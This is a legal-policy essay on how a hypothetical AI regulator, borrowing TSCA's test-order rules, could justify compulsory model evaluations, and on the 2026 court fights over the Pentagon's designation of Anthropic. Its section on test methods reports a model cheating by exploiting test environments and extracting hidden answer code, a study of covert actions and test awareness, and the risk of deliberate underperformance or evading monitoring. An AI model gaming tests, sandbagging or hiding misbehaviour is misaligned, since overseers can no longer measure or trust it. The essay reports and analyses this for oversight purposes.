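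In July 2026 the EPA published its *Draft Risk Evaluation for 1,1,2-Trichloroethane*, which includes an assessment of land vertebrates. The draft found an unreasonable risk to workers but none to consumers, the general population or the environment, according to the accompanying web page, EPA's *Risk Evaluation for 1,1,2-Trichloroethane*. The final version is due by 31 December 2026 under a court-approved settlement. If the EPA reached its draft conclusion without new data on birds, manufacturers can cite the evaluation as a precedent and say that a test the agency once called necessary turned out not to be.

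### How much of this applies to an AI order

Strictly, the statement of need applies to the power in section 4(a)(2), while the hypothetical order relies on the risk route in section 4(a)(1). But the agency must still support its finding that existing information is insufficient, which would take much the same explanation.

The invented law also omits TSCA's stricter standard of review, in section 19, so a court would probably apply the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test. An agency that ignored the developer's report would fail that test too, because *State Farm* requires agencies to consider every important aspect of the problem. An agency that merely asserted that the report was inadequate would be almost as likely to fail.

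The different standard may matter most for secret evidence. Much of what an AI agency knows about a model will be the developer's trade secrets or classified results. Under ordinary review, the agency could probably use this material to support reasons it had stated openly, but under Henderson's rule it could not. An agency unsure which rule it will face should publish as much of its analysis as it lawfully can and give the developer the confidential remainder with the order, so that the developer can't complain that it had to sue to learn the reasons.

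### The developer's own report

A developer can report its tests honestly and still not answer the agency's question. It may have tested an unfinished version of the model, or tested the model only with its safeguards switched on. It may have measured how much the model helps a human hacker, when the agency wants to know what the model can do alone. The agency can describe such a gap in a sentence or two without accusing anyone of bad faith.

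The agency will be tempted to justify the finding more broadly, on the ground that the developer controls the evidence. The developer decides which tests to run, when to stop and what to publish, and it loses money if the results delay the release. A reader who learns that the model failed five times cannot tell whether the developer left out a sixth attempt.

A developer's interest in the outcome is, on its own, a weak reason to find its report insufficient under a statute copied from TSCA. The Act states that manufacturers should be responsible for developing information about their chemicals, and section 4 makes them conduct the tests, so it would be odd to read it as treating a company's results as worthless because they came from the company. If that interest were enough, no developer's report could ever be sufficient, and having to make the finding would not limit the agency.

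The agency can make a stronger argument by pointing to the details missing from a developer's voluntary report. When the EPA orders a test, it chooses the method and receives the results, but a developer reporting voluntarily chooses both the method and what to publish. Because the developer has an interest in the result, the agency can add that it should not fill in the missing details by assumption.

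The agency should ask for those details before it issues the order. EPA officials objected to this step because they would have needed a rule to compel an answer, but an AI agency can quickly send a letter. If the developer supplies complete records, the agency may no longer need the order, or may need only a smaller one. If the developer refuses, the agency can record the refusal as evidence that the information is not reasonably available.

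A developer could also concede that the agency needs more information but insist on producing it itself, because section 4 mentions an outside tester only as someone whom several companies may appoint. The agency would reply that its power to set the test method lets it decide who carries out the test. That reading is arguable, but Congress should state in an AI law that the agency may send its own evaluators.

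### Voluntary government tests

If neither the Center for AI Standards and Innovation nor Britain's AISI has examined the new model, the agency should say so and state whether it asked the developer for voluntary access. If one of them has, the agency has to explain what the test left out. For example, a government team might have had two weeks with an early version but no chance to examine the version the developer plans to sell.

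A developer might offer voluntary access after it learns that an order is coming. The EPA's appeal for chemical data brought in information on far more chemicals than compulsory testing had, but it depended on each company's willingness to take part. An AI agency could reasonably turn down an offer that let the developer withdraw access halfway through or release the model before the evaluators had finished. But if the developer will sign a binding agreement covering the same 30 days, the agency would struggle to explain why it still needs an order. Section 4 provides for consent agreements on the risk route, so the agency should at least record why one would not work.

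Classified results pose a difficulty that chemical regulators seldom face. The June 2026 executive order calls for a classified process, and if that process showed that the new model was dangerous, the agency might be unable to say so in public. It could still accurately describe the gap in public information, but it could not honestly claim that the government did not know whether the model was dangerous.

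### Earlier models and the speed of replacement

The agency relies on the previous model's 3 successes in 10 attempts to make the risk finding, but to find existing information insufficient, it has to say that the previous model's results do not settle what the new one can do. These positions look contradictory at first, and the developer would argue that the agency must treat the evidence as either informative or uninformative.

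The EPA treated the egg study similarly, saying that injecting a chemical into eggs was not directly comparable to feeding it to birds, but that the harm to embryos showed a need for data on feeding. Henderson considered this part of the explanation adequate. The agency should explain in its order both why the existing evidence raises a suspicion of danger and why it is too weak to measure that danger, because the EPA lost over studies it had left unexplained.

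The second half is convincing because developers replace their models so quickly. Given jumps like the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in AISI's hardest simulation, even thorough tests of one model are little help in predicting how often the next will succeed. This is a better reason than the developer's control of the evidence, because the agency can name a missing fact without relying on claims about anyone's motives.

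The developer could respond that if results go out of date within months, the agency's evaluation will too. But the order concerns a decision about one model, and the results need to stay valid only while people use that model. A later update could change the model's abilities, so the agency should specify which version it wants to test and what it will do if the developer changes it.

A need for speed does not excuse an inadequate explanation, either. The EPA was behind schedule in 2022, and Henderson accepted this as a good reason to issue an order instead of a rule, but she still vacated the order because of what it left out.

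### When the order would duplicate existing work

The U.S. Code limits section 4's exemption for duplicate results to repeats of information that someone has submitted, or is developing, under a rule, order or consent agreement. A developer's voluntary report or a voluntary government test would not qualify, so the developer would have to argue instead that such work makes existing information sufficient.

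That argument should sometimes succeed. Suppose the developer had run 20 attempts on the final version, using a method at least as demanding as the agency's, and an outside team with access to the full logs had confirmed that all 20 failed. A model as capable as its predecessor, with a 30% chance of success on each attempt, would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing all 20 (0.7^20 is about 0.0008). The agency's only remaining reason to repeat the work would be a general distrust of developers, and a court should not accept that as a reason to spend $7 million.

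Partial overlap is more likely in practice, and the agency can then order only the missing part. Like the EPA, it can also invite the developer to submit existing studies. Thirty days would be too long to wait when the evaluation itself takes 30 days, but five working days would be enough for the developer to send results it already has. The invitation also protects the agency, because after *Vinyl Institute* a developer that ignored it would have trouble introducing the same results in court.

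### Two drafts for the hypothetical order

Both of the following statements are invented, including the details about the developer's report. The first is inadequate:

> The agency has reviewed the reasonably available information on the new model, including the developer's published report. This information is insufficient to assess the model's ability to attack computer networks. Developers have an interest in favourable results, and AI models change rapidly. The agency has identified no other method that could fill this gap, so testing is necessary.

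All of this may be true, but an agency could write the same paragraph about any model from any developer. The paragraph mentions the report but doesn't give its results or identify a flaw in it. The sentence about other methods closely resembles the one that failed in *Vinyl Institute*.

An adequate statement would be longer:

> The agency needs to know how often the final version of the new model can complete a network attack without human help, and existing information does not allow it to determine or predict this. The developer's report describes tests of a version saved six weeks before training ended. That version failed all five attempts, but a model that succeeded as often as the developer's previous model, which completed 3 of 10 attempts, would fail five times in a row about one time in six. The previous model's results give the agency reason to suspect the new model but do not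 show its success rate, because the improvement from one model to the next has varied widely. On 9 March the agency asked for the logs and any results on the final version, and proposed a binding agreement for a 30-day government evaluation. The developer sent the logs, replied that it had no later results, and declined the evaluation. No government body has tested the new model. The agency considered estimating the model's ability from the computation used to train it, but models trained with similar amounts of computation have performed very differently in network attacks. The agency will withdraw or narrow this order if the developer submits results that answer the question within five working days. The agency has published its analysis with this order, except for trade secrets, which it has sent to the developer.

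The figure of one in six is the previous model's failure rate raised to the fifth power (0.7^5 is about 0.17). It shows why five failures are not reassuring, without suggesting that the developer hid anything. The agency would also need documents to support each of these sentences. For instance, it could not say that models with similar training had performed differently unless it had compared some.

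The developer could still offer to run 20 attempts on the final version itself, for much less than the $7 million that the evaluation and the delay will cost. The statement shows that the agency lacks information, but not that 30 days of access for outside evaluators is the right way to get it.

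## The choice of test and its cost

An agency that has shown what it does not know must still justify the test it chose. In the hypothetical order, that choice includes the 30 days, the outside evaluators and the number of attempts, and *State Farm* requires the agency to connect it to the facts. Federal courts have considered similar objections to agency demands for clinical trials of fruit juice and studies of e-cigarettes.

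### One clinical trial or two

POM Wonderful claimed in advertisements that its pomegranate juice and supplements could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The Federal Trade Commission found the advertisements deceptive and ordered POM to support any unqualified claim about a disease with at least two randomised controlled trials. In these trials, researchers randomly assign people to receive the product or join a comparison group. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit let the commission require one trial but not two.

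The commission had given a reason for each feature of the trial it wanted. Its experts explained that a comparison group separates the effect of the product from the effects of time and of being treated at all. Assigning people at random makes the two groups similar, and hiding who is getting the product from both researchers and participants reduces bias. POM replied that a fruit is hard to disguise. The court pointed out that POM had paid for juice trials with a disguised placebo, and that the commission required disguise only where feasible. The court also did not accept expense as an excuse, because a company that could not afford a trial could still make a weaker claim and disclose the limits of its evidence.

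The commission justified requiring a second trial in five sentences. It cited its earlier orders, but the main ones dealt with painkillers, whose effects are hard to compare because pain is subjective. Its experts had called for two trials on heart disease but accepted that one could be enough for the other two conditions. It also cited POM's habit of promoting favourable studies and ignoring others. The court answered that every company under such an order has advertised unlawfully, and that another part of the order already made POM take account of all the evidence. The court agreed that a second trial would add reliability, but so would a third, so the commission needed a reason for choosing two.

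Because the order restricted advertising, the court applied the First Amendment and made the commission show a "reasonable fit" between the requirement and its purpose. An order to test an AI model does not normally restrict speech, so judges would probably give the agency more freedom to choose the number of attempts, though they would still expect a reason for it. An agency should also give separate reasons for each requirement. The court was able to remove the second trial and enforce the rest of the order because the explanation for the first trial did not depend on the second.

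### Changing the evidence that companies must supply

Makers of new tobacco products, including e-cigarettes, need the FDA's authorisation to sell them. The FDA rejected applications from two makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids because it found too little evidence that their flavours helped adult smokers more than plain tobacco flavour did. The companies said they had followed the agency's guidance on what studies to submit. Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that the Fifth Circuit agreed with them and accused the FDA of a "regulatory switcheroo".

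In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside, as SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* records. An agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons and considers whether people have seriously relied on the old one. Justice Alito found that the FDA's decisions were consistent enough with its earlier guidance, in which it had not promised to accept weaker studies. He added that a company's belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025).

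The FDA did not win on everything. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, the agency had called the companies' marketing plans "critical" but then did not read them, for the sake of "efficiency". The Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider, under a different standard, whether that mistake had made any difference.

An AI agency could easily get into the same dispute, because testing methods change every few months. Suppose its guidance tells developers to report ten attempts using their own tools. If it later rejects such a report because it wants 30 attempts with the agency's tools, it should acknowledge the change and explain it. This would be easier if the guidance had warned that methods will change. The developer would be in a stronger position than the e-cigarette companies, who had to prove their case to get an authorisation, because under a testing order the agency has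 to justify its demand.

### Cheaper tests first

Section 4 of TSCA restricts the choice of test more directly, because the EPA must normally require testing in tiers, starting with screening tests. A screening test for mutations in bacteria, for example, can take days, whereas a cancer study in rats typically doses the animals for two years.

The agency in the hypothetical order would lose little by starting with the first tier. It could argue that the previous model's 3 successes in 10 already justify an advanced test, but Judge Henderson called the standard for skipping the first tier high. The agency's evaluators could spend the first five days running the new model ten times on the simulation that the previous model finished. If the new model proved plainly incapable, the developer would avoid the other 25 days of delay and save about $2.5 million of the $3 million cost.

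The agency would have to choose its stopping rule carefully. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has only about a 3% chance of failing all ten (0.7^10), but one that succeeds on 10% has about a 35% chance (0.9^10), so stopping after ten failures would often end the evaluation too early. The evaluators could instead count completed steps, as AISI does, and continue whenever the new model got about as far as the old one, even if it never finished the task.

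The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more flexible rule for the burdens it imposes. Under 10 CFR 50.54(f), the holder of a reactor licence must answer the commission's questions under oath, so that the commission can decide whether to change, suspend or revoke the licence. The NRC must prepare its reasons before it sends the request, unless it is checking compliance with the existing licence terms. Those reasons must show that the burden is "justified in view of the potential safety significance of the issue", in the words of a parallel rule, *10 C.F.R. § 53.1580*. The NRC says its staff will have identified a potentially significant problem before they ask for this kind of information.

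A request under this rule can involve much more than paperwork. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC used the rule to have American reactor operators inspect their plants and reassess the earthquake and flood hazards. The rule requires the NRC to give a better reason for a larger burden, but not to put a price on safety. The same standard would suit an AI agency that has to choose between a letter, a five-day screen and a 30-day evaluation.

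### Why the method changes the result

Chemists have standard protocols for many tests, so two competent laboratories should get similar results. Evaluators of AI models agree less on method, and their choice of method can affect a result more than which model they test.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

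| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model on the same tasks. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

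The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks that January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed.

Results also vary with the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with a standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it saved. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations. The second result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first.

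In July, OpenAI had described a similar change for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

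A different harness might not change a hacking score as much as it changes a score on puzzle games. But an agency that used only a generic harness could underestimate what a capable customer would get from the model. If it used only the developer's best harness, it could not fairly compare the result with those of other models.

A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it recognises a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, describes training two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. For one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions in the tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the models more often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and they were less likely to act covertly when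 they thought so. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

Their experiments measured whether a model would misbehave, while the hypothetical order concerns what a model can do. For a test of ability, the corresponding worry is that a model might recognise the test and perform badly on purpose. METR reported "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited written reasoning, which can help evaluators notice deliberate failure. An agency should ask for the same access. It should also expect to learn only so much, because METR considers it impossible to check in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation whether a model has simply learned to evade its developer's monitoring. That would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

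### What the order should specify

An order that says only "evaluate the model's cyber abilities" would leave all these choices open. Section 4 of TSCA requires a test order to set out the test methods, and the hypothetical order could do so as follows:

| Detail | Requirement in the hypothetical order (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model version | The final version that the developer plans to release |
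| Tools | The agency's standard harness, and the one in which the developer gets the best results |
| Safeguards | Off to measure ability, then on to see whether testers can get round them |
| Number of runs | 30 with each harness |
| Scoring | Complete attacks, steps completed and cheating, each reported separately |
| Result that would matter | At least one complete attack without human help |

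Nuclear regulation offers a comparison for deciding which version of a model to test. Some electrical equipment has to keep working in an accident, and the NRC accepts four kinds of evidence that it will. A company can test an identical item, test a similar one, rely on experience with such items, or combine analysis with partial test data. If it tests a similar item, it has to add an analysis showing why the result carries over. An AI agency could accept tests of an earlier version with the same kind of analysis, and it should require new tests only if a later change could affect the model's hacking ability.

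METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. The agency should test the unprotected version first. If a model can't complete an attack without safeguards, there is little reason to spend time attacking them. If it can, the agency needs to know how well the safeguards work, because most customers will only have the protected version.

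The agency should base the number of runs on the success rate that would worry it. Suppose it wants to catch a model that succeeds 10% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one success is 65% with 10 runs, 88% with 20 and 96% with 30 (1 − 0.9^30). The agency can therefore explain why it chose 30 runs and does not need 60. The Federal Trade Commission could not give this kind of explanation for its second trial.

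The extra runs may also cost very little. A typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's hardest simulation cost $168, and at that price 30 runs would cost about $5,000. Most of the $4 million in the hypothetical order would therefore go on building the simulation and paying skilled people. The developer would have a stronger objection to the 30 days than to the cost, so the agency should publish a timetable showing how long each stage takes.

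Scoring is harder in a hacking test than in most others, because cheating may itself be evidence of danger. A model that breaks out of the simulation to steal the answer has not completed the task, but it has shown some ability to hack. Counting that run as an ordinary failure would mislead people. The agency should set its scoring rules before the first run, so that neither side can later choose the score that suits it best.

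The agency also has to say what it would do with a bad result. Under section 4(f) of TSCA, if test results or other information suggest a significant risk of serious or widespread harm, the EPA has 180 days to either start restricting the chemical under other sections or publish a finding that the risk is not unreasonable. The invented law has no such other sections, so the agency could not block the release. It could publish a warning, help companies defend their networks or urge the developer to strengthen its safeguards. The developer would object to paying $7 million for a test whose result nobody has to act on.

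### When an agency has to consider cost

Whether an agency must consider cost depends first on its statute. The Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards. Section 4 of TSCA, by contrast, requires the EPA to consider the relative costs of different test methods.

Many statutes are less explicit. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate hazardous pollutants from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA decided to regulate without considering cost, which it took into account only when it set the limits. It estimated that compliance would cost $9.6 billion a year, while the benefits of cutting those pollutants that it could express in dollars were $4 million to $6 million. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the agency could not call regulation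 "appropriate" without considering cost at all. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that considering cost at the later stage was enough.

The EPA had also estimated that its limits would bring tens of billions of dollars in other benefits, mainly from cutting fine soot. The majority did not count these in the agency's favour, because the EPA had not relied on them when it decided to regulate. Before it issues an order, an AI agency should therefore record every benefit it relies on.

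TSCA does not mention the cost of delaying a release, but the agency should include the $3 million in its estimate, because a court could treat the delay as an important aspect of the problem under *State Farm*. It should also publish the estimate, since the EPA's unpublished figure for the quail test did not help it in *Vinyl Institute*.

### The calculation for the hypothetical order

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the new model has a serious flaw, such as safeguards that let customers use it to attack real networks. Suppose also that the evaluation has a 50% chance of detecting the flaw, and that detecting it would avoid a loss of $1 billion. All three figures are invented. The expected benefit is the three multiplied together:

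0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $10 million

This is $3 million more than the cost. To find the break-even point, divide the cost by the value of the test when there is a flaw:

$7 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 billion) = 0.014, or 1.4%

On these assumptions, the evaluation costs more than it is worth if the chance of a flaw is below 1.4%. With the chance held at 2%, it would also cost more than it is worth if it detected fewer than 35% of flaws, or if the avoidable loss were less than $700 million. All of these figures are hard to defend. Simulated network attacks provide some evidence of what a model can do, but they do not show whether the chance of a serious flaw is 1% or 3%. On the same assumptions, the evaluation would be worth its cost at 3% but not at 1%.

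Proposing a cheaper test is a stronger objection for the developer than disputing the 2%. Suppose the developer could run 20 attempts itself for $500,000, without any delay, and detect 30% of serious flaws. The expected benefit would be $6 million and the net gain $5.5 million, compared with a net gain of $3 million from the agency's test. Moving from the developer's test to the agency's would add $4 million of benefit and $6.5 million of cost. The agency's test would have to detect more than 62.5% of flaws to be the better choice. As with POM's second trial, the agency has to justify the extra testing, not just testing in general.

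The agency can answer this if it has evidence that outside evaluators find more. The developer would choose the tools and scoring rules for its 20 attempts, and might not try to get round the safeguards in any of them. Voluntary outside testing also has limits. METR disclosed that it had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

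The simple calculation also assumes that someone acts on a bad result. If the developer fixed only half of the flaws that the evaluators found, the expected benefit would fall to $5 million, and the order would no longer be worth its cost. Congress could change that by giving the agency power to delay a dangerous release. The chance that the developer would have found the flaw without the order reduces the benefit in the same way.

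The $3 million also omits some costs. It covers the developer's loss from the delay, but not the loss to customers who would have used the model for something valuable, perhaps to defend their own networks. Evaluators could also leak trade secrets. A false alarm would cause further delay, though the expected cost may be small. If one sound model in 20 wrongly failed the test and lost another 30 days, the expected cost would be about $150,000 (0.98 × 0.05 × $3 million).

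Other omitted considerations favour the agency. A single figure of $1 billion leaves out the possibility of a much larger disaster, and most of the losses from a cyberattack would fall on people who never chose the risk. Developers might also test more carefully if they expected an outside evaluation, and the agency could reuse its simulation for the next model.

### Whether a court would demand the calculation

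A court would probably not require a calculation like this one. In *Michigan*, Justice Scalia let the EPA decide how to account for cost and said that it did not need a formal analysis that assigned a monetary value to each advantage and disadvantage. A court would still expect the agency to name the cheaper options, state roughly what each would cost and explain why they would not answer the agency's question.

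Publishing the calculation could make the order easier to attack. In *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit said that when an agency chooses to rely on a cost-benefit analysis, a serious flaw in the analysis can make the rule unreasonable. An unsupported 2% figure would be easy to challenge. But an agency that avoids numbers may overlook the developer's cheaper test, and a judge can notice that omission without a cost calculation.

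The agency would be safer publishing the break-even probability than claiming to know the true one. It could state that the evaluation is worth its cost if the chance of a serious flaw is above 1.4%, and then explain why it thinks the chance is higher, citing, for example, the rate at which testers got past the previous model's safeguards. A judge could review that explanation as an ordinary prediction about an uncertain technical matter, on which courts defer most to agencies.

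## What courts required of the first orders against an AI developer

No court appears to have ruled on an order to test an AI model. But in 2026 two courts reviewed procurement orders that barred the products of Anthropic, an AI developer, from defence work. These orders are relevant because Congress had required written findings for them, as it did for testing under TSCA. The Pentagon made very similar findings under two statutes on the same day. A judge in California held one set unlawful, and a month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other.

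### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

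On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

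The Pentagon relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code and on section 4713 of title 41, which comes from a 2018 act on supply chain security. The 2018 act lets a company petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March and challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal district court in California the same day.

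### What section 3252 requires

Congress passed what is now section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that the globalisation of the technology industry had exposed military computer systems to attack. The section defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must:

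- consult procurement officials or other relevant officials;
- determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing this risk, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
- tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they were not reasonably available.

The Pentagon's own regulations add a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

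### A four-page memorandum

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. She found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. It was dated 2 March, one day before the designation but three days after the two social media posts that Anthropic also challenged.

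Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He said the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms, claimed a role in approving operations, and became more hostile in the press.

The administrative record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could interfere with an operation. The company submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government did not dispute this evidence, and it changed its account of the danger. On 17 March, Michael warned in a declaration to the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he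 described only the risk from updates.

Lin answered that many suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and that the Pentagon controlled when it installed a new model. She also noted that the record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's existing tests would miss a hidden bias. A testing agency is in a better position on this point than the Pentagon was, because testing is one of the milder measures an agency should consider before banning a product.

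The remaining ground was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic. Lin held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions, bargaining stubbornly or explaining its position in public. She said even the greatest deference could not help the government, because it had given no concrete basis for suspecting sabotage.

### Procedural errors and a post on social media

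The government conceded procedural errors but called them harmless. Hegseth had repeated the statute's sentence about less intrusive measures without naming any. His six letters to congressional committees were identical, and none contained the discussion the statute requires. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence, and Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over AI assessments after a reorganisation, but he did not say that anyone had amended the regulation.

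Under Ninth Circuit precedent, which binds Lin's court, an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the decision. Lin could not rule out that more complete information would have changed Hegseth's mind.

The government admitted that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but argued that a court could not review it because the post announcing it was not a final agency action. Judge Lin disagreed, because Hegseth had called the decision final and effective immediately, and any company that kept working with both Anthropic and the military was in breach of it. She thought it was a close call whether his instruction to designate Anthropic was also final, and did not decide that question.

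If an official announces a compulsory AI test in an online post that also tells the developer to stop its release immediately, a court may treat the post as the order. The agency would then have to defend the order with whatever was in its file when the post was published.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

The leading case on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court held that the evidence would have allowed him to add the question, but five justices sent the decision back because the voting rights explanation appeared contrived.

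The Court explained that agencies must give genuine reasons so that courts and the public can examine them. A challenger has to show a serious mismatch between the agency's explanation and how it actually reached its decision. The Court did not forbid officials to have opinions before they see the evidence, and a judge cannot reject an adequate reason just because the official may also have had another.

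Lin found such a mismatch. Hegseth had ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael dated his memorandum the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the decision on the Tuesday. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted that an official could prefer an outcome in advance, but the agency there had spent six weeks reconsidering. The only earlier document supporting the designation was a contractor's report of 26 February, and Lin found no evidence of the alleged risks in it. The government also relied in court on a leaked message from Amodei to his staff. The article reporting the message appeared on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, so the message could not have been a reason for his decision, and *Chenery* barred the government from adding it as a reason afterwards.

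The government's conduct also contradicted its stated fears. It had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had recorded no supply chain concern before the dispute. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the company was essential to national security. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April several agencies discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Michael's email was not in the administrative record, but courts can look beyond the record when there are signs of bad faith. Lin said she would have reached the same result without the email.

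The judge also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing before the designation. She vacated the designation and barred the government from enforcing it. She refused to leave it in force while the Pentagon wrote better reasons, because the designation went beyond what the statute allowed as well as violating its procedures. The Pentagon could still stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

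Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, criticised Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. He agreed with her that invoking national security should not end judicial review. The uncertainty he describes could give the Pentagon a reason to want another supplier, but it does not show that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage, the risk that section 3252 required the secretary to find.

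### How the same facts satisfied section 4713

Section 4713 also requires written findings about necessity and less intrusive measures. According to the National Law Review, Hegseth found that keeping Claude in Pentagon systems posed a "significant supply chain risk", that removing it was necessary to protect national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He also found that an urgent national security interest required immediate action.

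The definition of the risk is broader than in section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. In his view, the company's motive did not matter because the statute concerns only what a supplier does to a product.

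This reading made up for most of the weaknesses in the Pentagon's evidence. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could control Claude after delivery, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited times Claude had refused government requests, even though Anthropic had later resolved those refusals. At the May hearing, Katsas had asked Anthropic's lawyer to set aside the heated language and the fear of a remote off switch, and said the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

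Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government could take a less intrusive measure and simply stop buying Claude. The majority doubted that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have harmed Anthropic's reputation less. It observed that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. It also accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing each use of Claude.

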